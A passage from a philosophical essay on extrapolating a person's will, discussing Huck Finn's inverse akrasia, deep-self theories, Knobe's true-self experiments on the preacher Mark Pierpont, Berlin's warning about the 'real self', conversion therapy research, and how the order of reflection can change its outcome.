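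Bennett therefore thinks that principles and sympathies should check each other. He thinks people need principles to guide them when meanness or anger makes their sympathies fail, but should revise any principle whose results they find intolerable. The poet Wilfred Owen revised his principles in something like this way when his experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near pacifist. But Bennett does not give his own sympathies a "blank cheque". He believes it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier sickened by particular incidents would have been right not to let them make him a pacifist.

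Bennett is also sure that his own morality could improve, meaning that it could change in ways he would later be glad of. Such gladness proves little, just like the calmer Fred's horror at his earlier self, since a Himmler who had stopped feeling sick might be delighted with the change. Bennett would call this a change for the worse, but he would be judging by his own morality, as he openly does when he calls Himmler's morality bad.

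### Reasons Huck can't state

Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment *akrasia*. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) use the term *inverse akrasia* for cases like Huck's, in which the judgment is mistaken and the person does the right thing in spite of it. They think Huck deserves praise. On their reading, as Rudy-Hiller describes it in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Huck also acts for the right reason, which is that Jim is a human being like himself. If so, Bennett is wrong to put all the reasons on the side of turning Jim in, because Huck is responding to a moral reason that he can't state or recognise as one.

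Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's later book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, repeats her comparison between a person with moral concern and someone who cares about keeping the house clean, who is more likely to notice dust on the windowsill. Huck may notice Jim's kindness and distress in much the same way, without drawing any conclusion about slavery.

The scene with the letter supports this reading better than the scene near Cairo does. Huck tears up the letter after remembering particular things Jim did for him, which most people would count as good reasons not to betray a friend. He also knows that he is choosing. Even in the scene near Cairo, a weak will might explain why he couldn't give Jim up, but it doesn't explain why he lied so skillfully to two armed men.

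Still, Huck's memories are mostly reasons for gratitude, and being grateful to Jim is different from seeing that Jim has a right to be free. If Jim's humanity moved Huck, one would expect him to feel something for a father who wants his children back, but he is appalled. His concern may extend only to people he has lived with. He also sympathizes with the "poor old woman" who had been good to him, and is troubled that he is being mean to her.

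The philosopher James Montmarquet objects that Huck never believes he should help Jim, and so can't act on that belief or deserve praise for doing so. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this by appealing to our everyday moral responses. Someone who grabs a stranger's arm to stop her stepping in front of a bus doesn't first form the belief that he ought to, and we admire him anyway. His case differs from Huck's, though, because Huck believes he ought to do the opposite and turn Jim in. That difference doesn't seem to matter to most people, who, in surveys that Oxford University Press describes, did not praise someone like Huck any less for his moral ignorance.

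Another objection is that Huck might say he doesn't want to be kind to Jim and just can't help it. He would then resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and it would be odd to praise him. This fairly describes how Huck sees himself near Cairo, but it doesn't fit his later decision about the letter, which he makes knowing that he has to choose "forever, betwixt two things". Huck seems to respond to some moral reasons that he can't state, but they are reasons for standing by Jim and don't yet amount to a rejection of slavery.

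### The whole self

When Huck kneels to pray, he regards his loyalty to Jim as a sin, so the loyalty is foreign to him by Frankfurt's early rule of endorsement. Arpaly and Schroeder reject theories that identify the self with reason or with what a person endorses. They hold that an action expresses a person more fully when the beliefs and desires behind it are better *integrated* into the whole personality. Beliefs and desires are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict with other deep attitudes. They can come from reason or appetite, and the person need not approve of them.

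Huck's affection for Jim is deep. He cries when he finds Jim gone, and he is bitter that anyone could sell him for "forty dirty dollars". Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that Huck is a good boy "with his heart in the right place". But his belief that he should return Jim is not shallow either, since it is connected with his gratitude to Miss Watson, his fear of hell and the shame he would feel if people at home found out. Both attitudes conflict with deep parts of him, so neither is perfectly integrated. The best evidence that his affection goes deeper is that he acts on it even when he thinks doing so will send him to hell.

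The philosopher Chandra Sripada gives a more definite account, in which a person's *deep self* consists of what they care about. As Rudy-Hiller summarises it, people who care about something want it for its own sake and are committed to continuing to want it. They also tend to judge it favourably, and their emotions depend on how it fares. People can be mistaken about what they care about. In one of Sripada's examples, a man with a puritanical upbringing judges that sex is sinful and thinks he cares about sexual propriety, but none of his attitudes fits this description.

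Huck wants Jim to be safe for Jim's own sake, and his emotions closely follow Jim's fortunes. He doesn't think it right to protect Jim, but he can't help seeing him favourably. It is harder to tell whether Huck also cares about returning runaway slaves. Rudy-Hiller borrows a distinction between accepting a norm and being *in the grip* of one. Someone may keep kosher strictly from childhood and then realise that the rules mean nothing to him. Huck could be in the grip of his neighbours' views on slavery in the same way. Yet he is overjoyed after writing the letter, and people don't usually feel such joy about things that mean nothing to them. A likely explanation is that he cares about being good and has learned from the people around him that a good boy would give Jim up.

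### A man with a deep hatred

Suppose Walter has hated the people of the next valley since he was a boy. His hatred affects whom he hires and which stories he believes, and he thinks of it as loyalty to his father, who hated them too. He also believes that everyone deserves equal treatment. He learned this at school and agrees with it whenever someone mentions it, but otherwise never thinks about it. One winter a flood drives a family out of that valley, and they ask to sleep in his barn.

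Walter resembles Huck because his deep attitude conflicts with a moral belief he picked up from other people. The whole-self rule therefore seems to favour his hatred, which is deeper than the belief and fits better with the rest of him. By Sripada's account, Walter cares about seeing the valley people fail, since he wants it for its own sake, would be sorry to stop wanting it, thinks they deserve it, and cheers up whenever they have bad luck. Sripada accepts that people can have such cares. Doug McConnell explains on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that Sripada thinks of the deep self as a mosaic of cares that often conflict, and calls the evil and self-destructive ones "impure". Walter would have to open the barn under the rule that Huck's case discredited, which is that a stated moral belief should win.

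Defenders of these theories can accept that the hatred is Walter's own, because they are trying to explain when people deserve praise or blame. If he turns the family away, his belief in equal treatment is a poor excuse, and it seems right to hold the hatred against him. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, asks why we praise or blame some people much less than others for the same actions. Her example is Flaubert's heroine Madame Bovary, whose enthusiasm for morality is suspicious because she dwells so much on the long gowns of pious ladies. Wanting to be good evidently doesn't earn someone much credit by itself, and Huck's case suggests that it isn't necessary for credit either. But whether someone deserves credit or blame for acting on a desire is a different question from whether anyone should help them satisfy it. We can blame Walter for his hatred because it is his, and still have no reason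 to help him keep the family out.

This answer is convincing, but it makes the theories less useful for extrapolating a person's will. They address whether a desire is the person's own, and Walter's case shows how little that establishes about what the person would want after longer thought. For the same reason, Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim, but this doesn't establish that he would want to protect Jim if he thought about it longer.

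The theories may not even be right about praise and blame. If Walter reluctantly lets the family in, telling himself that everyone deserves equal treatment, he acts on one of his shallowest attitudes. Under the whole-self rule, he would deserve little credit, though many people would admire him more than a man who found it easy. Rudy-Hiller raises a similar problem about blame by imagining a Huck identical to Twain's except that he overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. This Huck acts on a judgment unconnected to anything he cares about, yet he still seems to deserve blame. Rudy-Hiller concludes that people are responsible for the regard or disregard their actions show for others, whether or not it reveals who they really are.

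One could object that this Huck must care about something relevant, such as property rights. Rudy-Hiller replies that we can trace nearly any action to some care. We could even say that Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug because he cares about pleasure, though Sripada regards him as a clear example of someone whose action doesn't express his deep self. The reply works against Sripada, who holds that people are responsible only for actions that express their deep selves. It works less well against Arpaly and Schroeder, who can say that, since integration comes in degrees, this Huck deserves some blame, but less than a man who enjoys hunting runaways.

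### What Huck would want if he knew more

At the end of the novel, Tom Sawyer reveals that Miss Watson died two months earlier and freed Jim in her will. She had probably died before Huck wrote to her. If Huck had known this, he would have had no reason to write, and he could have stood by Jim with a clear conscience. Telling him would have been like telling Fred which box held the diamond, but it would not have changed his morality. When he hears the news, he remarks only that he finally understands how Tom, with his upbringing, could have helped to free a slave.

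Extrapolating Huck's will means asking what he would want if Jim were still a slave. His fear of hell depends on a belief about what God punishes, so anyone correcting his beliefs has to decide whether that one is true. Removing the fear wouldn't remove all his guilt, because near Cairo he feels guilty towards Miss Watson without thinking about hell.

Facts about slavery would do more to change Huck's mind. He thinks of Jim's children as the property of a stranger. He could learn what it is like for them to grow up without their father, and how much Jim misses them. He could also learn how far slave owners' interests had shaped what his neighbours believed. None of this proves that owning a person is wrong. Plenty of slave owners knew what they were doing to families, and Himmler knew that his victims suffered, but this knowledge did not stop them. Huck would probably change his mind because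 he finds it hard to harden himself against people once he has pictured them clearly. His sympathy would then help determine his new view, even though nobody had given it priority over his principles.

Huck would also need to think better. Bennett points out that Huck never considers revising his morality. It doesn't occur to him that helping Jim can't be theft because nobody can own a person. He isn't given to abstract thought. When he feels guilty about something he had no part in, he says he would poison a dog that had no more sense than a conscience. Because he doesn't question his morality, he thinks he must give up either Jim or being good. With more patience, he might see that he could keep both by changing his idea of goodness.

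His wish to become a better person is much less reliable, because such a wish is only as trustworthy as the person's idea of what is better. When Huck kneels to pray, he thinks a better boy would send the letter. If designers granted his wish before correcting any of his beliefs, they would produce a Huck who cared less about Jim, could pray without difficulty, and was relieved to have narrowly escaped hell. Fred's wish to be free of hatred was the best reason for preferring the calmer Fred, but Huck's equally sincere wish would lead him to betray his friend.

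If the designers correct Huck's beliefs first, the result depends on what he really wanted. If he wanted to be good, whatever goodness turns out to be, an informed Huck would help Jim and stop feeling guilty about it. If he wanted to be like the respectable people at home, he could know everything about slavery and still be ashamed of himself. Twain gives some reason to doubt that respectability matters so much to him. On the last page, Huck plans to run off to the Territory because Tom's Aunt Sally wants to adopt and civilise him, which he can't stand.

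In Yudkowsky's terms, the conclusion that slavery is wrong is at some distance from Huck, who would need a lot of explanation to accept it and might be outraged at first. He is at almost no distance from the conclusion that he shouldn't send the letter, since he reaches it by himself in a few minutes. Before he sent it, a friend could have asked him to wait and think about Jim, without telling him anything new. If he had still wanted to send it, she should have burned it for Jim's sake.

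## A Christian who condemned his own attraction to men

Mark Pierpont was an evangelical preacher who urged gay people to seek a cure, and he was attracted to men himself. The philosopher Joshua Knobe made him the main example in his 2011 *New York Times* essay "In Search of the True Self". Like Huck, Pierpont had religious beliefs that condemned something he felt strongly. Almost every modern reader sides with Huck's affection for Jim, but people who hear about Pierpont disagree about whether his beliefs or his attraction to men reflected his true self.

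### Pierpont's life

The fullest public account of Pierpont's life is Jessica Yu's 2007 documentary *Protagonist*. His family practised a harsh kind of Christianity, according to a review in The American Prospect that misspells his name, and as a young man he turned to the church to rid himself of desires he considered sinful. He became a missionary, married and had a son. In the early 1980s he won some fame as a preacher who had overcome his homosexuality. In WORLD's *Is it wrong to be certain?*, a review for evangelical readers, Janie Cheaney recounts that after Pierpont preached at a revival meeting in Indonesia, a young man came forward and embraced him, and Pierpont recognised something in himself that he could not surrender. A few weeks later, alone in his car, he cried out to God that he wanted a man. After a promiscuous period, he found happiness with a life partner and made some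 peace with his faith.

Pierpont knew about his attraction and fought it, so it was a disowned desire rather than a repressed one. That made him different from any men in Adams, Wright and Lohr's experiment who really were unaware of their arousal.

Pierpont's later life does not settle what his extrapolated will was. He did have longer to think and came to know himself better, which are two of the improvements Yudkowsky asks for, and he ended up with a man. But Yu did not choose him for her film at random. She told Rountree, in *We Can Be Heroes*, that she had originally looked for people who had had a sudden "dark epiphany", and that they also had to accept responsibility for what they had done. A preacher who resisted his attraction all his life and died content would not have been in the film. Pierpont's approval of his present life is also weak evidence by itself, for the same reason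 that the calmer Fred's horror was.

Reviewers of the film disagreed about him too. Killer Movie Reviews describes his attraction to men as his "most fundamental desires" and says a fundamentalist culture forced him to deny them. Cheaney finds little fault with the beliefs he preached. She thinks he went wrong by putting his faith in an image of himself as a man who had conquered temptation. In her view, he then replaced this false self with a "supposedly true self" that was only another idol.

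Many philosophers would have given Pierpont's faith priority for reasons unrelated to Christianity. One of them, David DeGrazia, quoted in Practical Ethics, says that "who we are has everything to do with what we value". Pierpont valued his faith and condemned his attraction, so on this view being true to himself required fighting the attraction. Frankfurt's early rule of endorsement gives the same result. Knobe reports that the general public more often takes the opposite view, that Pierpont's desires showed who he was whether or not he approved of them.

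### Two men called Mark

Knobe suspected that most people follow neither rule consistently. He thought they first judge which way of living is worthwhile, then assign whatever supports it to the true self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this idea in three studies, published as *Value Judgments and the True Self*, and found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. For example, observers tend to think that a violent drunk's true self has emerged when he becomes a model citizen, but if a model citizen becomes a violent drunk, they look for something that happened to him.

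To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the fact that people disagree about which changes are good. They described people who had changed an important part of their lives, sometimes in ways conservatives would welcome and sometimes in ways liberals would. Conservatives and liberals were each more inclined to say that the true self had emerged when their own side would welcome the change.

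Knobe's *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self* describes the test closest to Pierpont's case, in which a man's moral belief conflicts with his feelings. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two stories. In one, Mark is a secular humanist who teaches that there is nothing wrong with being gay and coaches people in overcoming their prejudices, but he openly admits that he feels disgust towards gay people. In the other, Mark is an evangelical Christian who teaches that homosexuality is a sin and coaches people in resisting it, but he openly admits that he is attracted to men. Participants said whether Mark's moral belief was part of his true self, and then whether they were liberal or conservative.

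A large majority of liberals said that the humanist's belief was part of his true self. Conservatives tended to think that his disgust was his true self, and that he had picked up the belief from a politically correct culture. The answers reversed for the Christian. Liberals tended to see his attraction as his true self and his religion as something covering it. Conservatives saw his faith as his true self and thought he had acquired the attraction from other people or from society. Neither group consistently identified a person with his reflective beliefs or with his feelings.

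The two stories differ in how much each man would have to give up. The Christian feels a desire for sex and perhaps love, which he could build a life around, while the humanist feels an aversion and would lose little by being rid of it. A liberal could treat the two men differently for that reason, without relying on her views on homosexuality. Conservatives may also have different factual beliefs about where same-sex attraction comes from and whether it can change. Their explanation that Mark acquired it from society could be one of these beliefs, or they could have invented it to defend an answer they had already reached. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the researchers assigned the stories at random but could not assign anyone's politics.

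The question was also rather crude. When Knobe put it to an audience of scientists and philosophers, one asked how to answer if both sides belonged to Mark's true self. Knobe told him to answer yes. Participants who answered yes for that reason could not have been distinguished from those who thought that only Mark's belief belonged to his true self.

### How well the finding holds up

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with about 800 people and again found the general tendency to see the true self more in good changes than in bad ones. PCI Registered Reports (2025), which reviewed the work, certified that none of the data existed until reviewers had accepted the study plan, so the researchers couldn't adjust their hypotheses to fit the results.

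However, the effect was smaller in the replication than in the original study. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, compares them using partial eta squared, the share of variation in people's answers explained by the type of change after setting other effects aside. When participants chose between fixed answers, it was 0.39 in the original study (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23). These intervals don't overlap, so the original study probably overestimated the effect.

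Lee and Feldman's *Reply to decision letter #372* reports that, on one measure, people gave good changes an average true-self rating of 68.4 (SD 20.3) and bad changes 54.9 (SD 24.8). They rated morally neutral changes lower than either. This complicates the usual summary, since people don't simply exclude whatever they think is bad from the true self. They also seem to think that moral changes of any kind reveal more about a person than neutral ones.

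The replication did not include the stories about the two Marks, which come from the third study. This omission matters for understanding divided people, because the first two studies are about someone who changes from one way of living to another. Judging that a reformed drunk has become himself may be different from judging which of two attitudes belongs to a man who has both at once.

Beliefs about the true self also seem to affect other judgments. Knobe describes a study by the psychologist David Pizarro in which participants blamed a man less for smashing another driver's car windows if he was overcome by rage than if he did it after calm reflection. But they praised a woman for giving a homeless man her jacket just as much if she was overcome by compassion as if she had thought about it first. One possible explanation is that people attribute the compassion to her true self but not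 the rage to his. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) tested explanations of this kind in five experiments, using the same materials as earlier studies. They found that beliefs about a good true self helped to explain why observers' moral views affect their judgments of what someone values, whether he is happy, whether he is weak-willed, and whether he deserves praise or blame.

The result about happiness matters most for extrapolation, because observers who can't decide which side of Pierpont is really his may still be influenced by their own morality if they ask instead which life would make him happy. Those who disapprove of gay relationships may be slow to believe that he is happy with his partner, and those who disapprove of his old religion may be equally slow to believe that a celibate preacher is content.

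De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (2018), tested whether only Westerners or people who think well of humankind believe that the true self is good. Their first study found the same belief among Americans with a low opinion of humankind. Their second compared Americans with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Psychologists consider the self more *interdependent* in those three countries, meaning that people define themselves more by their relationships. The tendency to see the true self as good was similar in all four countries.

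Anthropologists and others debated this evidence in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*. One contributor objected that most anthropologists find the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures too vague to discuss, and that evidence about the importance of moral traits does little to show whether everyone distinguishes a self from a true self. The psychologist Nina Strohminger replied that she and her co-authors claim only that the idea is robust across several cultures. Her reply seems fair, but a questionnaire about someone's true self already supplies the idea, so it can show that people in Colombia know how to use it but not how often they would use it unprompted.

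### Whose morality the extrapolation follows

Suppose that Helen, a liberal, and Martin, a conservative, each have to extrapolate the will of Mark, the evangelical Christian, by keeping whatever belongs to his true self and discarding the rest. Helen keeps the attraction and discards the belief that it is sinful, and Martin does the reverse. Each sincerely reports having discovered what Mark really wants. They may have the same information about him, in which case only their moral views explain why their reports differ.

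The most worrying implication of the experiments is that Helen could impose her morality on Mark without either of them noticing, which would be worse than imposing it openly. More information might not help much, since the film's reviewers had listened to Pierpont talk about his own life and still came to different conclusions. Helen could at least check herself by imagining the humanist Mark. If she would side with the humanist's belief but the Christian's attraction, she needs to name a difference between the two men that doesn't depend on her approval. She may have one, such as how much the Christian would lose, but she should then rely on that difference, not on a claim about his true self.

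Helen could try to avoid the problem by putting Yudkowsky's filter question to Mark and asking whether he wants the attraction included in his volition. Mark will say no. His wish to be free of the attraction may be just as sincere and long-standing as Fred's wish to be free of hatred. If Helen grants Fred's wish but not Mark's, it is probably because she thinks hatred is bad and attraction to men isn't.

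A better reason to distinguish them is that Fred still wished to be free of hatred after he learned that there were no celestial beings. Mark wants to lose his attraction because he believes God condemns it, and if that belief is false, his wish may depend on a mistake, as Fred's request for box A did. But then somebody has to decide whether the belief is false, and a designer who decides this for every religious person will change a great many wills at once. Deciding whether God exists would not be enough, since Pierpont kept much of his faith after he stopped fighting his attraction.

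Knobe's own explanation is that "true self" is an evaluative concept, so calling something part of Mark's true self is partly saying that it is worth living by. People use "true" this way when they say that a dishonest researcher with a laboratory and a doctorate isn't a true scientist. If this explanation is correct, neither Helen nor Martin has made a mistake about Mark's psychology. They are having an ordinary moral disagreement, and one of them might be right.

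This may well describe how people talk, but it cannot help Helen choose between Mark's attitudes. She would have to decide which attitude was good before she could know which was truly his, so she could not cite his true self to support her decision. The concept would also imply that nobody is bad deep down. The contributor to Practical Ethics objects that a plausible account has to allow for someone whose true self is racist or opportunistic. Walter has hated the people of the next valley since childhood, yet the concept would imply that his hatred is not really his because his neighbours disapprove of it.

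The contributor would rather say that Pierpont's faith and his attraction both define who he is, just as someone can be both shy and eager for company. In The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), the writer Noah Millman similarly suggests that Pierpont himself would think "the 'real' him is the one in conflict". We would then ask, as a separate moral question, which parts of himself Pierpont has reason to be faithful to. One advantage of this approach is that anyone who answers has to admit to making a moral judgment. It also fits the facts about Pierpont better than choosing his faith or his attraction alone, since he suffered for both for years.

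The experiments don't settle the ownership question, because they study observers. If football fans see more fouls by the opposing team, it doesn't follow that there are no fouls. But the experiments do weaken one kind of evidence about ownership. Philosophers often test their theories against readers' intuitions about a case. Readers agree that the craving of Frankfurt's addict isn't really his own and that Huck is good at heart, and they also agree that addiction is harmful and slavery is wrong. Their agreement about who these people really are may come from their agreement about what is good. A theory that explains readers' reactions to Huck may therefore be explaining their opposition to slavery.

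One could also give up the idea of a true self. In Metamagician3000's *Joshua Knobe on the "true self"* (2011), the philosopher Russell Blackford doubts that there is such a thing, and says there are only questions about what we most want when we really think about it. This view is close to extrapolated volition, and it avoids the misleading phrase "true self". But it doesn't tell Helen how to work out what Mark would most want, and she can favour her own side just as easily when she imagines his reflections as when she looks for his true self.

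Pierpont's sense of having found himself is some evidence that his new life with his partner is better for him. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) argue that feeling authentic can matter to people's well-being even if no literal true self exists. Most people have absorbed the belief that a good life means following one's true self, so they take the feeling as a sign that they are living well. The feeling is much weaker evidence that the attraction was Pierpont's real self all along, since a convert may feel the same on the day he joins a church.

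### Berlin's warning

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained how the idea of a real self can justify tyranny. He distinguished between being free from interference by others and being one's own master. People often describe self-mastery by dividing a person into a higher self, which reasons and considers the long term, and a lower self, which is full of unruly desires and needs discipline. They may then identify the higher self with something larger than the individual, such as a church, a nation or a state. Whoever speaks for that larger body can ignore what a man says he wants and force him to obey, while claiming that this is what he really wills.

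Berlin accepted that forcing someone to do something for his own good might sometimes be justified, and might even leave him freer in the end. He objected to the further claim that this isn't force, because the person has unknowingly willed it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were something he is not, or not yet, with what he actually chooses.

Yudkowsky's "volition" is very nearly what a person would choose if he were something he is not yet. But Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's volition from his decision. People who keep that distinction can say that Pierpont's volition differs from his decision and still admit that acting on the volition would mean overruling him. They would commit what Berlin calls impersonation if they told Pierpont that he had agreed.

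Attempts to change people's sexual orientation fit Berlin's description closely. On this view, the believer has a higher self that loves God and a lower self that desires men, and his church claims to know what the higher self wants. The pressure can be severe even without violence. Post (2026) interviewed Timothy Schraeder Rodriguez, who spent eight years in conversion therapy, constantly hearing that his evangelical community would accept him only if he changed. He may have consented to every session, but he could not have refused without risking his place among the people he knew. He eventually concluded that "there was nothing about me that needed to change". A child whose parents send him to such a programme has even less say.

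In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the published research and concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. Blosnich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,518 American adults from sexual minorities, about 7% of whom had been through such an effort. Their odds of having seriously considered suicide were nearly twice those of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for childhood hardships. The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed the survey and objected that many of them had first considered suicide before the effort to change their orientation, so the association may not show the effort's effect. Reports of success need at least as much caution. Throckmorton, in *Blog Theme*, says that he made a film in 2004 about five people who had supposedly become straight through religion, and stopped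 selling it in 2007 after learning that it was inaccurate for at least four of them. Some organisations also counted abstinence or a stronger sense of masculinity as change, so they could count a man as a success even if his attraction to men stayed the same.

If Pierpont was praying to lose an attraction that prayer was very unlikely to remove, his wish rested on a mistake, like asking for a box because you wrongly believe it holds a diamond. John Paulk, once a leader of the ex-gay movement, made the same mistake. Religion News Service's *John Paulk disavowed conversion therapy* (2026) quotes his 2013 apology, in which he wrote, "I truly believed that it would happen." But even if Pierpont had known that his attraction would stay, he would still have had to decide whether to look for a partner, stay with his wife, or live alone.

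Berlin's objection would apply even to a safe and reliable treatment. Pierpont's church would still not have been entitled to impose it on him on the grounds that his real self was a Christian. Someone who wanted to keep him away from his church, convinced that he was really a gay man who had been taught to hate himself, would be impersonating him just as much.

Governments can restrict conversion therapy without deciding who anyone really is. Colorado banned licensed therapists from attempting it with people under eighteen, and one could defend the ban by citing the risk of harm and how little choice a child has. Post reports that the US Supreme Court ruled against the ban by eight votes to one in 2026. Even if the court was right, a therapist's legal freedom to offer a treatment doesn't show that it serves the client's will.

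### Advice without force

Berlin's warning is about coercion, but an extrapolation can also be useful to someone who doesn't intend to coerce anybody. A friend of Pierpont's in 1982 could have worked out that he would probably still be attracted to men in twenty years, and that he would regret having promised audiences otherwise. She could have told him so, introduced him to Christians who had made different choices, and left him to decide. This would also have followed Yudkowsky's advice that friends not act on a volition the other person wouldn't readily agree to. If Pierpont had heard her out and gone on preaching, she would have had no right to cancel his tour, but she could still have warned the young men who came to him for a cure.

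Therapists can give advice in this spirit. After he became a critic of therapies that promise to change clients' attractions, Throckmorton worked with the psychologist Mark Yarhouse on *sexual identity therapy*, which helps clients live by their own values without trying to change whom they are attracted to. A client may decide to stay celibate or to revise his values. A therapist who thinks celibacy would make him miserable can say so. The therapist still has plenty of room to steer the client, but the client at least hears a prediction he can dispute.

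If Pierpont's friend says, "I think you'd be happier with a man", he can ask why she thinks so and tell her she is wrong. But if she says, "The real you wants a man", his denials count as further signs of how deeply he has buried his real self, much as Lanzer's did for Freud. Claims about a person's real self can also influence him without giving him a reason. Knobe describes an experiment in which Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols told some participants that the self stays much the same over time and others that it changes radically. Participants then divided a bonus between themselves and a charity. The information made almost no difference when the money was due in a week, but when it was due in a year, those told they would change radically gave more away. How much people cared about their later selves depended partly on what someone had just told them. A preacher who hears that the man he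 would become is his real self may likewise defer to that man, although he has learned nothing new about what that man would be like.

Advice can also turn into force when the adviser controls something the other person can't do without. A pastor who tells a young man God's plan for him, and also decides whether he keeps his job at the church, is pressuring him as well as advising him. To give only advice, the pastor would have to let him keep the job whatever the young man decided.

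## A person whose reflection ends differently depending on its order

A friend who only wanted to inform Pierpont would still have had to decide what to tell him first. The order is usually a matter of tact, but if the first thing he heard changed how he took everything after it, two honest friends could tell him the same things in different orders and leave him wanting different lives. Anyone extrapolating his will would face the same difficulty. Order also mattered for Huck, since designers who granted his wish to be good before correcting his beliefs would have made him worse. That order was clearly a mistake, but it is harder to know what to do when neither order is clearly wrong.

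### Daniel and Leo

In this invented example, Daniel hates Leo with a strength of 4 and believes with a strength of 5 that killing is wrong. He acts on whichever attitude is stronger, so for now he leaves Leo alone. Someone extrapolating his will has two corrections to make. In correction K, Daniel learns what Leo did to his brother, which adds 2 to his hatred. In correction W, he becomes more like the person he wishes to be. He wishes to stop being divided and sides with whichever attitude is stronger at that moment, so W halves the weaker one.

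| Order | At the start | After the first correction | After the second correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, then K | hatred 4, conviction 5 | hatred 2, conviction 5 | hatred 4, conviction 5 | He spares Leo |
| K, then W | hatred 4, conviction 5 | hatred 6, conviction 5 | hatred 6, conviction 2.5 | He kills Leo |

If W comes first, Daniel's hatred falls to 2 because it is the weaker attitude at that point. The news about his brother then brings it back up to 4, which is still not enough to make him act. If K comes first, his hatred becomes stronger than his conviction, and W then weakens the conviction instead.

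Both versions of Daniel know what Leo did, and both have become more like the person they wished to be. Applying W again doesn't make them converge. In the Daniel who spares Leo, hatred falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1, while conviction stays at 5. In the Daniel who kills him, conviction falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.625, while hatred stays at 6. Each approves of how he turned out and would choose the same improvement again. The Daniel who spares Leo is relieved that he calmed down before he heard the news, while the other is glad he heard it before he could calm down.

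The order doesn't always matter. Suppose that K adds some other amount, k, to Daniel's hatred. If K comes first, he changes sides when 4 + k is more than 5, so when k is more than 1. If W comes first, he changes sides when 2 + k is more than 5, so when k is more than 3. He spares Leo in either order if k is below 1, and kills him in either order if k is above 3. The order decides the outcome only when k is between 1 and 3. In general, for a starting hatred h and a stronger conviction c, the order decides the outcome when k is between c − h and c − h/2. The width of this range is h/2, so the range is wider when the hatred is stronger to begin with.

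Learning facts need not by itself make the result depend on order. A careful reasoner in Fred's place who hears two clues about the diamond will reach the same conclusion whichever comes first. Daniel's result varies because the direction of W's effect depends on his state at the time. If he wished to be free of hatred however strong it was, as Fred perhaps does, W would always halve the hatred. He would then end with a hatred of 4 in one order and 3 in the other, and would spare Leo in both. But plenty of people want to stop feeling torn without having decided which side they want to win. Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness doesn't help them choose, because they, like Daniel, can become wholehearted either way.

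Yudkowsky's measures of spread and muddle may also fail to capture the problem. Once someone fixes the order, Daniel's volition is perfectly predictable and contains no contradiction. It has spread only if we treat the order as uncertain.

One could always correct beliefs first. That was the better order for Huck, and Yudkowsky recommends roughly this when he starts from what a person would choose if they knew more and thought faster. For Daniel, it leads to the killing. The rule is still defensible, because a Daniel who calms his hatred before he knows what Leo did is giving up something he doesn't yet understand. But if he learns what Leo did first, he is angrier than he has ever been when he decides what sort of man to be, and most of us would advise a friend against deciding in that state. Both considerations are reasonable, and neither is a fact that Daniel has overlooked.

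### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's full-information account uses a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, which contains nothing like W. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt wanted to define "good" as what it is rational to desire, meaning what someone would desire after this procedure. The person draws information from the accepted science of the day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic, and repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of it that would have a specific effect on his desires. Someone who has feared all dogs since one bit him as a child might keep picturing how rarely dogs bite, until the fear faded or turned out to be one that facts could not remove.

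Brandt called this reflection "value-free" because nobody praises or scolds the person or asks what sort of man he would like to be. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, disputes the label because the procedure favours self-scrutiny and analysis over intuition and spontaneity. The chapter accepts this, since it regards some such commitment as necessary for rational discussion. The commitment matters more in Daniel's case, because spending weeks vividly picturing his brother's injuries does more than inform him about them.

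Velleman objects that the results will vary with how the person represents the facts. Daniel could learn what Leo did from a line in a court record or from a photograph of his brother in hospital. Suppose the record would add 0.5 to his hatred and the photograph would add 4. By the earlier arithmetic, Daniel would spare Leo in either order if he read the record, and would kill him in either order if he saw the photograph. He learns that Leo beat his brother in both cases, so there is no single answer to what he would want if he knew this, unless someone decides how he learns it.

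Brandt can reply that he asked for vivid representation, which favours the photograph. But Daniel could picture Leo begging for his life just as vividly, and a requirement of vividness doesn't settle which things he should dwell on. If Daniel has to picture every fact in every way, he must do so in some order, and the first pictures may affect how he reacts to the later ones.

Going over the facts many times is a better defence, because Daniel would then consider each one both before and after every other, and any advantage from coming first might wear off. This would work if he kept an open mind between rounds. But if he began taking sides after the first round, as W makes him do, further rounds could just confirm the first result.

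### Judging a life by living it

Full-information accounts usually require more than facts about one enemy. To say which life would be best for someone, an informed counterpart has to know what each possible life would be like for that person. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that no single point of view could include all this knowledge. Descriptions can't convey some experiences to people who haven't had them, and if the counterpart lives the lives one after another, the earlier lives will affect how it experiences the later ones. One of Sobel's examples is growing up Amish without knowing any other way of life. Someone who remembers ten years in a city can't find out what that upbringing is like. He could live the Amish life first, but he would then experience the city as a man raised among the Amish.

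One remedy is to have the counterpart forget each life before starting the next, so that he comes to each one fresh, and to give him back all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that the counterpart's judgment could then be trusted. Regaining all the memories at once might overwhelm the counterpart, and he might come to see the ordinary person's life much as we see life after severe brain damage. He could then advise that the person would be better off dead.

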